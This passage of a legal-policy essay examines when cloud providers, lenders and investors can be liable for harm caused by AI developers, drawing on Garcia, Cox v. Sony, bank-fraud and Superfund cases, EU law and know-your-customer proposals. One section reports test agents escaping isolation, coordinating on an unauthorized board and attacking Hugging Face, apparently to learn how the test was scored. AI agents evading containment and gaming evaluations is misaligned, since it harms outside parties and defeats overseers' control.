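| State of mind | No sign of wanting the attack to succeed | Aware of the underlying model's dangers |
| Duration | Several years | About nine months before the death |

The court mentions the note in its account of the facts, but its reasons mainly concern the chips, so the order gives little guidance on a financier that supplies only money. It might help a plaintiff show that a cloud company had a close relationship with its customer, especially where the company accepts a stake instead of cash.

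### When a supplier's contribution becomes a component

Garcia's second claim against Google did not require proof of knowledge. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable for a component that was not itself defective if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

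The component in *Garcia* was Google's AI technology. The Florida court ruled that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. The court treated the chips as evidence that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. A cloud company that rented out the same chips but contributed no model could argue that it had supplied no component.

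Plaintiffs could reply that the chips were themselves a component, but they would struggle to show that the chips were defective, because a processor that calculates correctly works just as well for a safe model as for a harmful one. They would instead have to show that the provider helped design the product around its chips. The court contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker that had designed seats together with the carmaker Saturn and still had not participated enough to be liable. A cloud company that helps a customer make its model run faster could rely on the car-seat case.

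*Garcia* is more worrying for companies that provide models for others to build on. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the court's reasoning might make any such company strictly liable for what somebody else's product does. Goldman, a law professor, expects this would push model makers to offer only their own products. Large cloud companies often supply models as well as renting out computing power, so one company might face a weak claim over the chips and a stronger one over the model.

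### Is configuring a cloud service ordinary business?

Google asked the court for permission to appeal before trial, and two technology trade associations supported it. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argue that the court misunderstood what it means to fit a cloud service to a customer's needs. Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from a range that Google sold to many businesses, as every corporate cloud customer does. They argue that if this is enough for aiding and abetting, companies that process payments, send text messages or speed up websites could face similar claims, since their customers configure those services too.

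The brief is persuasive about customization. The test in *Taamneh* is whether the defendant culpably took part in a wrong, and fitting a service to one customer shows only that the supplier paid attention to the customer's wishes. A landlord who builds shelves for a shop doesn't thereby take part in the shop's sale of stolen goods. Customization would be better evidence if it had helped the customer commit the wrong, for instance if a cloud company had disabled a safety control so that a customer could run an attack.

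The associations' argument is less persuasive about the rest of Garcia's case. Her lawyers also alleged that Google had invented the underlying technology, studied its dangers and refused to release it. A payment processor would rarely know that much about a customer's product. The associations also compare Google with companies that serve thousands of websites and cannot review each one, which poorly describes frontier computing. Amazon and Anthropic negotiated their cloud contract individually, and Amazon can assign staff to follow so large a customer. Amazon would find it easier to argue that it did nothing wrong than that it hardly knew Anthropic.

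### What the Garcia order decided

The judge issued the order in response to a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case before the parties exchange evidence. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. In *Garcia*, one federal judge thought they would. The order does not establish that Google knew the app was defective, that the app was built on Google's model, or that the app or the model caused Sewell's death. Other judges may find its reasoning useful but don't have to adopt it.

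Evidence from Google could have changed the result at summary judgment, when a court reviews the evidence and can end a case without a trial. Goldman points out that Google or Character Technologies may have dealt with the concerns about LaMDA after 2021. If Google believed the danger had been fixed, it would be hard to prove that Google actually knew the later app was defective. Google's contracts could also have shown how much of the cloud service was specific to Character Technologies.

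The defendants also argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which could have defeated the claims against all of them. The court wrote that it was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", which left the defence available later. It let the product claims proceed only for defects in the app's design, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not for ideas that the chatbot expressed. A cloud company in a similar case could defend itself with either point, because aiding and abetting requires that its customer committed a wrong.

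No court reached these questions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

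*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that represented the family, describes the order as a path towards claims against large companies that fund and provide infrastructure for harmful products. The order does help later plaintiffs draft a complaint. But few compute providers have employed a customer's founders and rejected an early version of its product as unsafe. Without facts like those, a plaintiff would probably struggle to show actual knowledge even at the first stage of a case.

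### Cox v. Sony and a supplier's knowledge

Two months after the settlement, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a copyright case that makes it harder to hold suppliers liable based on what they know. Cox was an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox 163,148 notices of illegal copying on particular connections. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded Sony and the other music companies $1 billion.

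The Court overturned the verdict. It held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Plaintiffs can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no other substantial or commercially significant use. Knowing that some customers will infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

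Under this rule, a cloud company would rarely be liable for renting out chips, because chips have so many lawful uses. The rule also shows why customization was a weak basis for liability in *Garcia*. Google allegedly tailored its service to Character Technologies, but liability under *Cox* depends on whether the provider tailored its service to the wrongful conduct. A cluster built to Character Technologies' exact requirements could still run a harmless chatbot.

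*Cox* does not directly govern injury claims like Garcia's. It concerns copyright liability, which judges developed around a federal statute, while wrongful-death claims usually come under state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' copyright infringement. Defendants in injury cases will no doubt cite it too, but a judge could reasonably find *Taamneh* the closer precedent.

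Two justices agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the Court should have applied aiding-and-abetting law. Justice Sotomayor, writing for both, explained that courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, a court can treat the supplier as having intended to help, even if they did not want anyone to be shot. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been a relative, a hotel guest or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

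The opinion draws a similar lesson from Mexico's failed lawsuit against American gun makers, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025. The manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns illegally to people who supplied Mexican drug cartels. But they sold through independent distributors, and Mexico did not plausibly allege that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible. Mexico accused them of helping with many illegal sales in general, without identifying particular ones.

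A cloud company knows more about a frontier developer than Cox knew about the people on its network, because it contracts with a named business. But to be liable, it must also know that the customer is committing a wrong, and training a powerful model is usually lawful. Even under Sotomayor's approach, a general belief that frontier AI might one day cause a disaster would fall far short of knowing that one customer's project was practically certain to hurt someone.

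### The claim that Microsoft approved a release

The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft in California in December 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Adams's son had killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The lawsuit accuses Microsoft of more than supplying computers, and it also lists 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors as defendants. The complaint describes the case as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party.

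The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short (Fortune, 2025). If the estate can prove this, it could avoid much of the argument over ordinary cloud services, because approving a release is a deliberate act that concerns one product, and knowing about shortened tests is more specific than knowing that chatbots can be harmful. The estate would still have to show that Microsoft's approval made a difference. Microsoft could also reply that knowing a product had been poorly tested is different from knowing that it was defective.

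This kind of claim gives cloud companies a reason to avoid reviewing developers' safety tests. A partner that reviews the tests may be able to prevent a dangerous release, but the review gives it knowledge and makes it partly responsible for the decision, which leaves it more legally exposed than a partner that only rents out chips. If courts held partners liable for every mistaken review, cloud companies might give up the inspection rights that could make them useful gatekeepers. A negligence rule would reduce this problem if it excused a partner that reviewed the tests carefully but was wrong.

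Negligence may be a more realistic basis for such claims than strict liability. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Anat Lior, also a law professor, thinks frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. On that view, Microsoft's alleged approval matters more than the number of chips it supplied.

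### Rented compute under the EU Product Liability Directive

Changes in European law seem to bring cloud companies closer to product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so injured people need only prove that the product was defective and caused their damage. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the product defective and was integrated into or connected with it under the manufacturer's control.

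A component can be intangible, and can include what the directive calls a related service. This is a digital service that is integrated into a product or connected with it, and without which the product could not perform one or more of its functions. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the directive's rules, give the example of the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. They exclude internet access because the product's manufacturer does not control it.

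Computing power used for training probably does not qualify. Training is over by the time a developer puts its model on the market, and the model would keep working even if the company that supplied those chips closed down. The chips that run the finished model are a harder case. If they stop, an online chatbot cannot answer, which seems to satisfy the definition. The developer also chooses its cloud company and decides how to connect the service, so it has more control over that service than over a user's internet connection. But under the recitals, the directive does not cover services as such, and a court might regard rented computing power as general infrastructure like internet access. The text is unclear on this point, so courts will have to interpret it.

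Even if running a model counts as a related service, the cloud company would be liable only if its own service was defective and made the product defective. For example, if a security flaw in the cloud service let an intruder change a medical chatbot's answers and a patient took a fatal dose as a result, the patient's family might have a claim against the cloud company. If the chatbot recommended the fatal dose because the developer trained it badly, the cloud service would not have been defective, and the claim would be against the developer. The directive also gives component makers a defence where the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

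The directive therefore makes cloud companies more accountable for faults in their own services, but it hardly makes them answerable for dangerous AI that others design. It defines products broadly but limits the losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. A company that lost its servers in an AI-driven attack would have to sue under national law, where rules on negligence and on helping others commit wrongs still apply.

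### What a supplier would have had to know about the Hugging Face intrusion

Such an attack took place on July 11–13, 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked. More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios.

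Suppose an outside cloud company supplied the chips and Hugging Face sued it for aiding and abetting. Hugging Face would first have to identify a wrong by OpenAI, because the agents are not legal persons and cannot commit a tort that the cloud company could assist. An intentional intrusion would be difficult to prove because OpenAI did not send the agents to attack Hugging Face. The more natural claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to contain agents whose ability to attack computers it was testing.

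That makes the knowledge requirement harder to meet. The cloud company would have to know that the containment was inadequate, or that the agents had escaped and were attacking a real company. Knowing that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test would not be enough, because developers have good reasons to run such tests. OpenAI itself did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A supplier with less access to the test is unlikely to have known sooner.

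Billing and hardware data would not have revealed much, because hundreds of agents attacking a website could use about as much computing power as hundreds solving practice problems. A cloud company might have been able to see traffic going to Hugging Face, but AI developers routinely download models and data from there. To recognize the attack, the company would probably have needed the agents' messages or logs of what they did on Hugging Face's systems, and cloud companies usually promise not to read that kind of customer data.

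The case would look different if Hugging Face had called the cloud company on July 12, identified the accounts behind the attack and sent convincing proof. If an engineer had confirmed the report and a manager had decided to keep the chips running, the company would have knowingly supplied the computing power that a specific customer needed for a specific attack. Sotomayor's reasoning might allow a court to infer that the company intended to help. The company would cite *Taamneh* and argue that it had no duty to cut off a customer and had only failed to do so. That argument could succeed, but it would be weaker than Twitter's because the company's service would have been powering the attack as it happened.

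The public announcement could not have prompted such a call, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The published reports would matter more in a lawsuit over a later attack. Any company that rents chips to OpenAI can now learn that this kind of test has gone wrong once, so a plaintiff could more easily argue that the company should have asked how the next test would be contained. That would support a negligence claim if a court or legislature recognized a duty to ask. To prove aiding and abetting, the plaintiff would still have to show that the company knew the new test was unsafe.

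## When lenders and shareholders answer for a borrower's harm

To hold a financier liable when it supplied only money, victims have to show that it knowingly helped the borrower commit a wrong, or that it controlled the borrower so closely that it should answer for the borrower's conduct. They can't sue it for making a defective component, the claim Megan Garcia brought against Google, because it supplied no part of the product. Most of the useful precedents are fraud and pollution cases, and one is a human rights case against a French bank.

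### Warning signs that a bank ignored

Douglas Lamm lost just over $1 million after his investment adviser put his money into worthless promissory notes. State Street, the bank that held his account, accepted the notes on his behalf and listed them on his monthly statements. According to Lamm's complaint, some were signed by the adviser's own firm instead of the company that supposedly owed the money, and others were payable to a business at the firm's address. Lamm argued that State Street was liable for aiding the fraud. Judge Jordan disagreed in *Lamm v. State Street Bank and Trust* (2014), because the defects showed at most that the bank should have known about the fraud, and Florida law requires actual knowledge.

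Lamm also sued for negligence and lost because State Street had agreed only to keep his assets and follow the adviser's instructions. The contract allowed the bank to refuse unsuitable securities, but the court treated this as a right the bank could choose not to use. By the same reasoning, a loan agreement that entitles a bank to see a developer's safety tests would not oblige the bank to look at them. A stranger injured by a borrower's AI system would have even less reason to expect the bank's protection than Lamm, who was the bank's own customer.

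A financier that takes responsibility for checking a developer's safety may be more exposed to liability. Jordan distinguished an earlier case in which auditors had accepted evidence from the company they were supposed to audit independently. This contradicted their role so plainly that it strongly suggested they knew something was wrong. An investor that advertised its own safety reviews but relied entirely on the developer's word might be closer to those auditors than to State Street.

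### What a bank's own investigators found

George Theodule, who presented himself as a Christian pastor, promised Haitian-American investors that he would double their money within 90 days. He had taken more than $68 million from them by the time regulators intervened in December 2008. For five months he kept some of the money at a bank that Wells Fargo later bought, moving more than $38 million through his accounts there. Jonathan Perlman, the court-appointed receiver for Theodule's companies, sued Wells Fargo for aiding the fraud.

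Perlman's first complaint described dozens of linked accounts, thousands of deposits in even dollar amounts, large cash withdrawals and no sign of any investing. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2014), three weeks after deciding Lamm's case, the Eleventh Circuit found this complaint insufficient because the facts might have aroused suspicion but did not oblige the bank to investigate.

His second complaint added testimony from one of the bank's fraud investigators. She had found activity that would "raise the hair on the back of your neck", and within days she and a colleague decided to contact state law enforcement. The colleague wrote in an internal report that he was restraining the accounts, but they stayed open for about three more months. The investigator testified that the bank routinely closed such accounts within 30 days. The Eleventh Circuit held that these facts, if true, could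 show that the bank knew about the fraud.

Both complaints described mostly the same transactions, but the second also alleged that people inside the bank had examined them and reached a conclusion. Perlman did not succeed against Bank of America over the same fraud, because he had given the court no details of what else he could allege. The Wells Fargo case settled for $3.175 million, according to Ponzitracker's *Wells Fargo Settles Florida Ponzi Case For $3.175 Million*. That is about 8% of the money Theodule moved through the bank.

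Wells Fargo's problem was that it had investigated and then kept serving Theodule. A bank that closed the accounts promptly would have had a much better defence. But a bank can't be sure its managers will act on what its investigators find, so it has another reason not to investigate.

Plaintiffs have since found it easier to avoid early dismissal. In *Otto Candies v. Citigroup*, creditors of OSA, a Mexican oil-services company, accused Citigroup of ignoring forged documents while it earned millions in interest. KTT Law's *Eleventh Circuit Revives Billion Dollar Fraud Suit Against Citigroup* reports that the appeals court restored all seven of their claims. Lower courts had been dismissing such lawsuits unless the complaint supported a "strong inference" of knowledge. According to the law firm Maderal Byrne (2025), plaintiffs now only have to allege actual knowledge in general terms. They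 must still prove it later, but if the case survives, they can question employees under oath, which is how Perlman got his best evidence.

Lenders to frontier developers have an advantage that these banks lacked, because a Ponzi scheme is unlawful from the start and training a model usually isn't. A bank expert who read a developer's test results wouldn't know of a wrong unless the developer had, for example, lied to a regulator about those results or released a model that a statute required it to withhold.

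### The verdict against BNP Paribas

In October 2025, a federal jury in Manhattan found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for atrocities by the Sudanese government and awarded three refugees a total of $20.75 million. The refugees argued that the bank had deliberately handled billions of dollars of transactions for the government, and that this money had paid for a campaign of violence, according to *Historic human rights verdict*, a statement by Hausfeld, one of their law firms.

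Knowledge was probably easier to prove against the bank than it would be against an ordinary lender. The transactions took place between 1997 and 2011, when Sudan was under American sanctions, so the bank could hardly claim it had no warning about its customer. Hon (2026) notes in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* that the bank pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating those sanctions. The penalties in that criminal case came to almost $9 billion.

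The bank's defence concerns the link between its services and the violence. In *Sudan Litigation* (2025), BNP Paribas says that it financed trade in goods such as cotton, oil and grain, never weapons, and that Swiss and European law allowed this. It complains that the judge kept the jury from hearing evidence on that point. Money is interchangeable, though, so a government can spend its oil revenue on rifles even if its bank never sees an arms contract. But if that were enough for liability, any bank that served a government might have to answer for whatever the government did. A general-purpose loan to an AI developer raises the same problem.

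Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to set the verdict aside in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026). The bank then appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The Swiss and American governments and four banking associations, including SIFMA, filed briefs supporting the bank in *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026). Berger Montague, a law firm, filed an opposing brief for four African human rights organizations, which urge the court to reject what they describe as the bank's claim that no financial institution can ever be liable for aiding genocide. The appeal was still pending in late November 2026.

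Much more than the $20.75 million award depends on the appeal, because more than 20,000 other refugees might seek damages, according to DiCello Levitt's *Historic Human Rights Verdict* (2025), a statement by another of the refugees' law firms. At the average award so far, their claims would total about $138 billion, but that is a poor forecast because Judge Hellerstein plans to try claims individually, and other juries may award less or nothing. The bank's shares fell sharply after the verdict as investors began to expect a settlement in the billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Drops as Sudan Verdict Raises Fear of Costly Settlement* (2025). Hellerstein has delayed the remaining claims during the appeal.

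The verdict applies Swiss law, so an American court hearing an ordinary injury claim wouldn't have to follow it even if the Second Circuit upheld it. In August 2026, the same court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit accusing Deutsche Bank of facilitating the financing of Islamic State, as Law360's *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims* reports. The families of three people the group had killed sued the bank for taking part in a human trafficking venture, but they had not adequately alleged that it did so.

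### When an owner or lender has too much control

Shareholders usually keep their limited liability even if they knew the company was doing something dangerous. To make them pay, a court has to pierce the corporate veil, which means treating the company and its owner as one. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test for this in *Garcia*. The owner must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it fraudulently or for another improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff through that use.

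Garcia relied on this test to bring Character Technologies' founders before the Florida court. She alleged that they had created the company to get around Google's safety rules, and that they later returned to Google and left only a shell behind. The court gave her 90 days to gather evidence on whether it had jurisdiction over the founders, but didn't decide whether her allegations were true.

One decision the Florida court cited found complete domination where a parent company made payments essentially so that its subsidiary could pay its bills as they came due. That might worry an investor that funds a struggling developer from month to month. But paying a company's bills is not an improper purpose, so a plaintiff would also have to prove one, such as a plan to leave the developer with too little money to pay its victims.

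Courts pierce the corporate veil more often than the strict test suggests, though rarely in cases that resemble frontier AI. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. They did so less often in tort cases than in contract cases, and never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company. People tend to bring cases they have some hope of winning, so the 40% figure overstates the risk to a typical owner. The risk seems close to zero for the funds that bought Anthropic shares at its public listing.

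A lender can also lose its protection by controlling the borrower so closely that the borrower becomes its agent. In *Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court held Cargill, a large grain trader, liable for about $2 million that a failed local grain company owed to farmers. Cargill had financed the company, bought most of its grain, and repeatedly told it how to run its finances. Cargill could also audit the company's books, and the company needed Cargill's consent to pay dividends or mortgage property.

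Many of these terms are common in loan agreements, where lawyers call the borrower's promises covenants. The court acknowledged this, but thought that together they went further than an ordinary loan, partly because Cargill wanted a source of grain as well as repayment. Amazon and Nvidia have similarly mixed motives when they finance developers that buy their computing power or chips. But the Cargill case concerned unpaid bills, and to make a financier liable as a principal for injuries, victims would usually have to show that it controlled how the developer did the dangerous work, which a limit on the developer's debt would not show.

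### Superfund's experiment with lenders

The United States has tested lender liability most fully in toxic waste law. Superfund, a 1980 federal statute, made the owners and operators of polluted sites strictly liable for cleaning them up. One company could owe the whole cost if there was no reasonable way to divide the harm. In some states, a lender with a mortgage technically owns the property, so Congress exempted lenders that held ownership rights mainly to protect a loan. A lender lost this exemption if it participated in managing the site, but the statute didn't define participation.

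*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) concerned a cloth-printing plant in Georgia. Fleet, a finance company, had lent money against the plant's unpaid customer invoices and held the plant and its equipment as security. After the plant stopped printing, Fleet allegedly decided when the plant could ship its remaining goods, what price to charge for them, and when to lay off workers. Fleet later hired a contractor to auction the equipment. Government inspectors then found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them.

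The Eleventh Circuit ruled that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's financial management to be able to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence. The judges expected this to make lenders investigate borrowers' waste systems and insist on better ones. They said lenders could still safely monitor a borrower's business, but lenders had no clear way to tell how much involvement was too much. Another appeals court ruled the same year that a lender had to do some actual managing to be liable, and that an unused power to intervene was not enough.

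The Environmental Protection Agency tried to settle the question with a regulation in 1992, but a court struck it down two years later. Congress amended the statute in 1996. A lender now participates in management only if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the borrower's operations as a manager would. Being able to influence the borrower isn't enough. The amendment also protects lenders that write environmental covenants into a loan, inspect the site, or require the borrower to clean it up. A lender can foreclose without losing this protection if it tries to sell the property as soon as is commercially reasonable.

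The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to parent companies in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about a chemical plant in Michigan. A parent company is liable for a subsidiary's pollution if a court can pierce the corporate veil or if the parent itself managed the plant's pollution-related operations. Supervising the subsidiary's budget or setting general policies is normal for an owner and does not create this liability.

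Many of the subsidiary's directors and officers also worked for the parent. The Court presumed that such people act for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its business. It was more concerned about an environmental manager who worked only for the parent but played a conspicuous part in managing the plant's toxic risks. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine his role.

### What liability did to pollution and lending

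In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used the 1998 *Bestfoods* decision to test whether a parent company's liability affects pollution. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent was liable, so the decision gave parents more new protection in some parts of the country than in others. Akey and Appel compared changes in toxic emissions at the more affected plants with changes elsewhere, and found that stronger protection increased emissions by 5–9%. Subsidiaries seemed to be spending less on pollution controls rather than producing more.

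This is good evidence that owners respond when their own money is at risk, but the conditions were favourable. A parent company can usually order its subsidiary to install a filter and check the emissions every year. Investors in a frontier developer may be unable to order a precaution or reliably measure whether it works. The result therefore applies more directly to a technology group that owns its AI laboratory than to a pension fund with 1% of the shares.

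Hansmann and Kraakman's examples of companies splitting up to avoid liability seem to be part of a wider pattern. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard and estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. These attempts would have removed some of the deterrence that the law seemed to create.

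The evidence on lenders is weaker. In the early 1990s, while lenders were still alarmed by *Fleet Factors*, the American Bankers Association surveyed about 1,700 community banks. More than 60% said they had rejected loan applications because of possible environmental liability, and nearly half had stopped lending to certain types of business. Only about one in seven had paid to clean up a property that secured a loan. The association was lobbying for an exemption at the time, so it had a reason to publicize alarming answers, and the survey had no comparison group.

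If the answers were roughly accurate, lender liability changed who could borrow, but the answers don't show whether it made borrowers pollute less. A bank that refuses to lend to any dry cleaner in town punishes careful and careless ones alike and gives neither a reason to improve. Banks that can't tell a good safety programme from a bad one might treat frontier developers the same way. This would be a drawback of liability if the developers' work was worth financing, but part of its purpose if a legislature wanted less frontier training.

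### An investor on a frontier developer's board

Suppose a fund owns 8% of a frontier developer and one of its partners sits on the board. A month before a release, the directors receive a report that the model can write computer worms and that its safeguards are easy to remove. The partner can say nothing, press for a delay, or vote to go ahead. The table shows how the bank and pollution cases might apply to different kinds of involvement, though they are only a rough guide for AI.

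| What the investor does | As evidence that it knew of a wrong | As evidence that it controlled the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sets ordinary limits on debt and spending | Little | Little, unless combined with much else |
| Has an unused right to inspect safety tests | Little | Some under *Fleet Factors*, little under the 1996 Act |
| Appoints a director | Some, if the director passes on what they learn | Little, while the director acts for the developer |
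| Receives a report of a serious flaw and does nothing | Strong, if releasing the model would be unlawful | Little |
| Orders the release against staff advice | Strong, on the same condition | Strong |

The partner's knowledge might count as the fund's. In *Chang v. JPMorgan Chase Bank* (2017), Judge Pryor let a fraud victim proceed with claims against a bank whose employee had allegedly assisted in the fraud. Because of that alleged assistance, the court could attribute the employee's knowledge to the bank, as The WBK Firm's *Eleventh Circuit Rules Bank’s Failure to Stop Theft of Deposit Funds* explains. The bank's failure to stop the theft could then amount to substantial assistance.

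Reading a safety report as a director is not comparable to helping with a theft, and *Bestfoods* suggests that a director normally acts for the company whose board they sit on. The fund's position would be worse if the partner forwarded the report to colleagues at the fund, and worse still if those colleagues replied that a delay would hurt the share price. The fund itself would then know about the flaw and would have encouraged the release. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the release was wrongful.

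Pressing for a delay carries some legal risk, even though it ought to be the safest choice. If the fund uses a contractual veto to stop one release and later lets another go ahead, a plaintiff can argue that the fund was making the safety decisions. That argument is weak if the fund vetoed one release in five years, and stronger if the developer needed its approval for every release. Amazon largely avoids this problem because it has no seat on Anthropic's board.

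A rough calculation shows why a fund might prefer not to review a developer's new model. Suppose a review has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, the developer fixes three-quarters of the flaws it hears about, and each unfixed flaw has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm. The review then prevents $30 million of expected harm, but there is a 5% chance that the fund learns of a flaw the developer doesn't fix. If a court would make the fund pay for the harm in that case, but not if it had never done the review, the review adds $10 million to the fund's expected liability. The fund's shares would be worth more if the developer avoided a disaster, but a fund with 8% of the company would gain at most $2.4 million from the review.

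The 1996 Act largely removes this penalty by letting a lender inspect the site and demand improvements without becoming liable. The same approach could protect an AI investor that reviews tests or asks for a delay, while leaving it liable if it orders a dangerous release. The ARCH Act's exemption for passive investors does something similar, though only for claims under that act. But such protection gives an investor no new reason to pay for a review, because it is protected from liability with or without one.

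*Fleet Factors* gave lenders that reason, since a lender with enough influence could be liable whether or not it had investigated. But many banks apparently refused to lend as a result, and under Pitchford's model the borrowers who still got loans might even have taken less care. A legislature could instead require large investors to conduct the review, penalize those that skip it, and protect those that carry it out honestly. The fund in the example would then no longer save $10 million by staying ignorant. It would still have to find reviewers who could recognize a dangerous model, and the developer would have to give them access.

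## Duties on compute providers to check and report their customers

Since November 19, 2026, American export rules have required data centres outside the United States to check whether customers renting their most advanced chips belong to companies from China and certain other countries. The rules largely don't cover whether a customer's AI is dangerous. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a broader scheme based on banking law. Cloud companies would identify anyone using enough computing power to train a frontier model and report the riskiest customers to the government.

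### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a compute provider could play in regulating AI. As a securer, it protects its customers' models and data from theft. Large providers already do this with guards, access controls and firewalls, which probably stop opportunistic thieves but not hackers working for a government. As a record keeper, it records who used its chips and how much they used. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they are doing what they said they would do. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

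A provider that only keeps records doesn't have to examine them until an investigator asks. A provider that also verifies its customers must examine its records, and may learn something that makes it liable, as Wells Fargo did when its investigators looked into George Theodule's accounts. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty, so a legislature could require records on every large customer but reports on only a few.

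A provider can easily close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues found that it couldn't shut down one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running unless it could see the customer's code or data. A cloud company worried about a single Anthropic model might be unable to stop it without cutting off Anthropic entirely. It could instead reduce the number of chips available to Anthropic until a regulator had investigated, much as a bank delays a suspicious payment.

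### What a provider can learn without reading code

The table shows how useful Heim and colleagues think each kind of information would be for checking customers.

| Information | What it helps to show | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and login locations | Who the customer is | Often, by giving false details |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all, because the bill depends on it |
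| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| How busy the chips and their memory are | The type of job and the amount of computation | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and training data | What the model is meant to do | Providers normally can't see this at all |

Large training runs are fairly distinctive. In 2024 they typically used tens of thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collected such measurements to improve their service.

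Software can sort jobs by these patterns, though the evidence so far comes from tests that were easier than real conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, most of which researchers had run themselves on only a few kinds of hardware. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a month and must by law report ten of them. Software that is right about 95% of jobs would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 50 that don't need to be reported.

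Heim and colleagues would therefore combine the software with customers' declarations of what they plan to do. The provider would compare these declarations with the measurements and investigate any mismatch. A false declaration would also be useful evidence in court, since it is much easier to prove that a customer lied about training a model than that the model was dangerous.

### Counting the computation

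Estimating how much computation a customer has used is called compute accounting. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they actually achieve (their utilization), and the time they run. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilization for 90 days. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the total is:

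50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

This would exceed the 10²⁶ operations suggested in the ARCH Act after about 58 days. A provider that knew only the number of chips and the hours billed would have to allow for 100% utilization, which gives a maximum of 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

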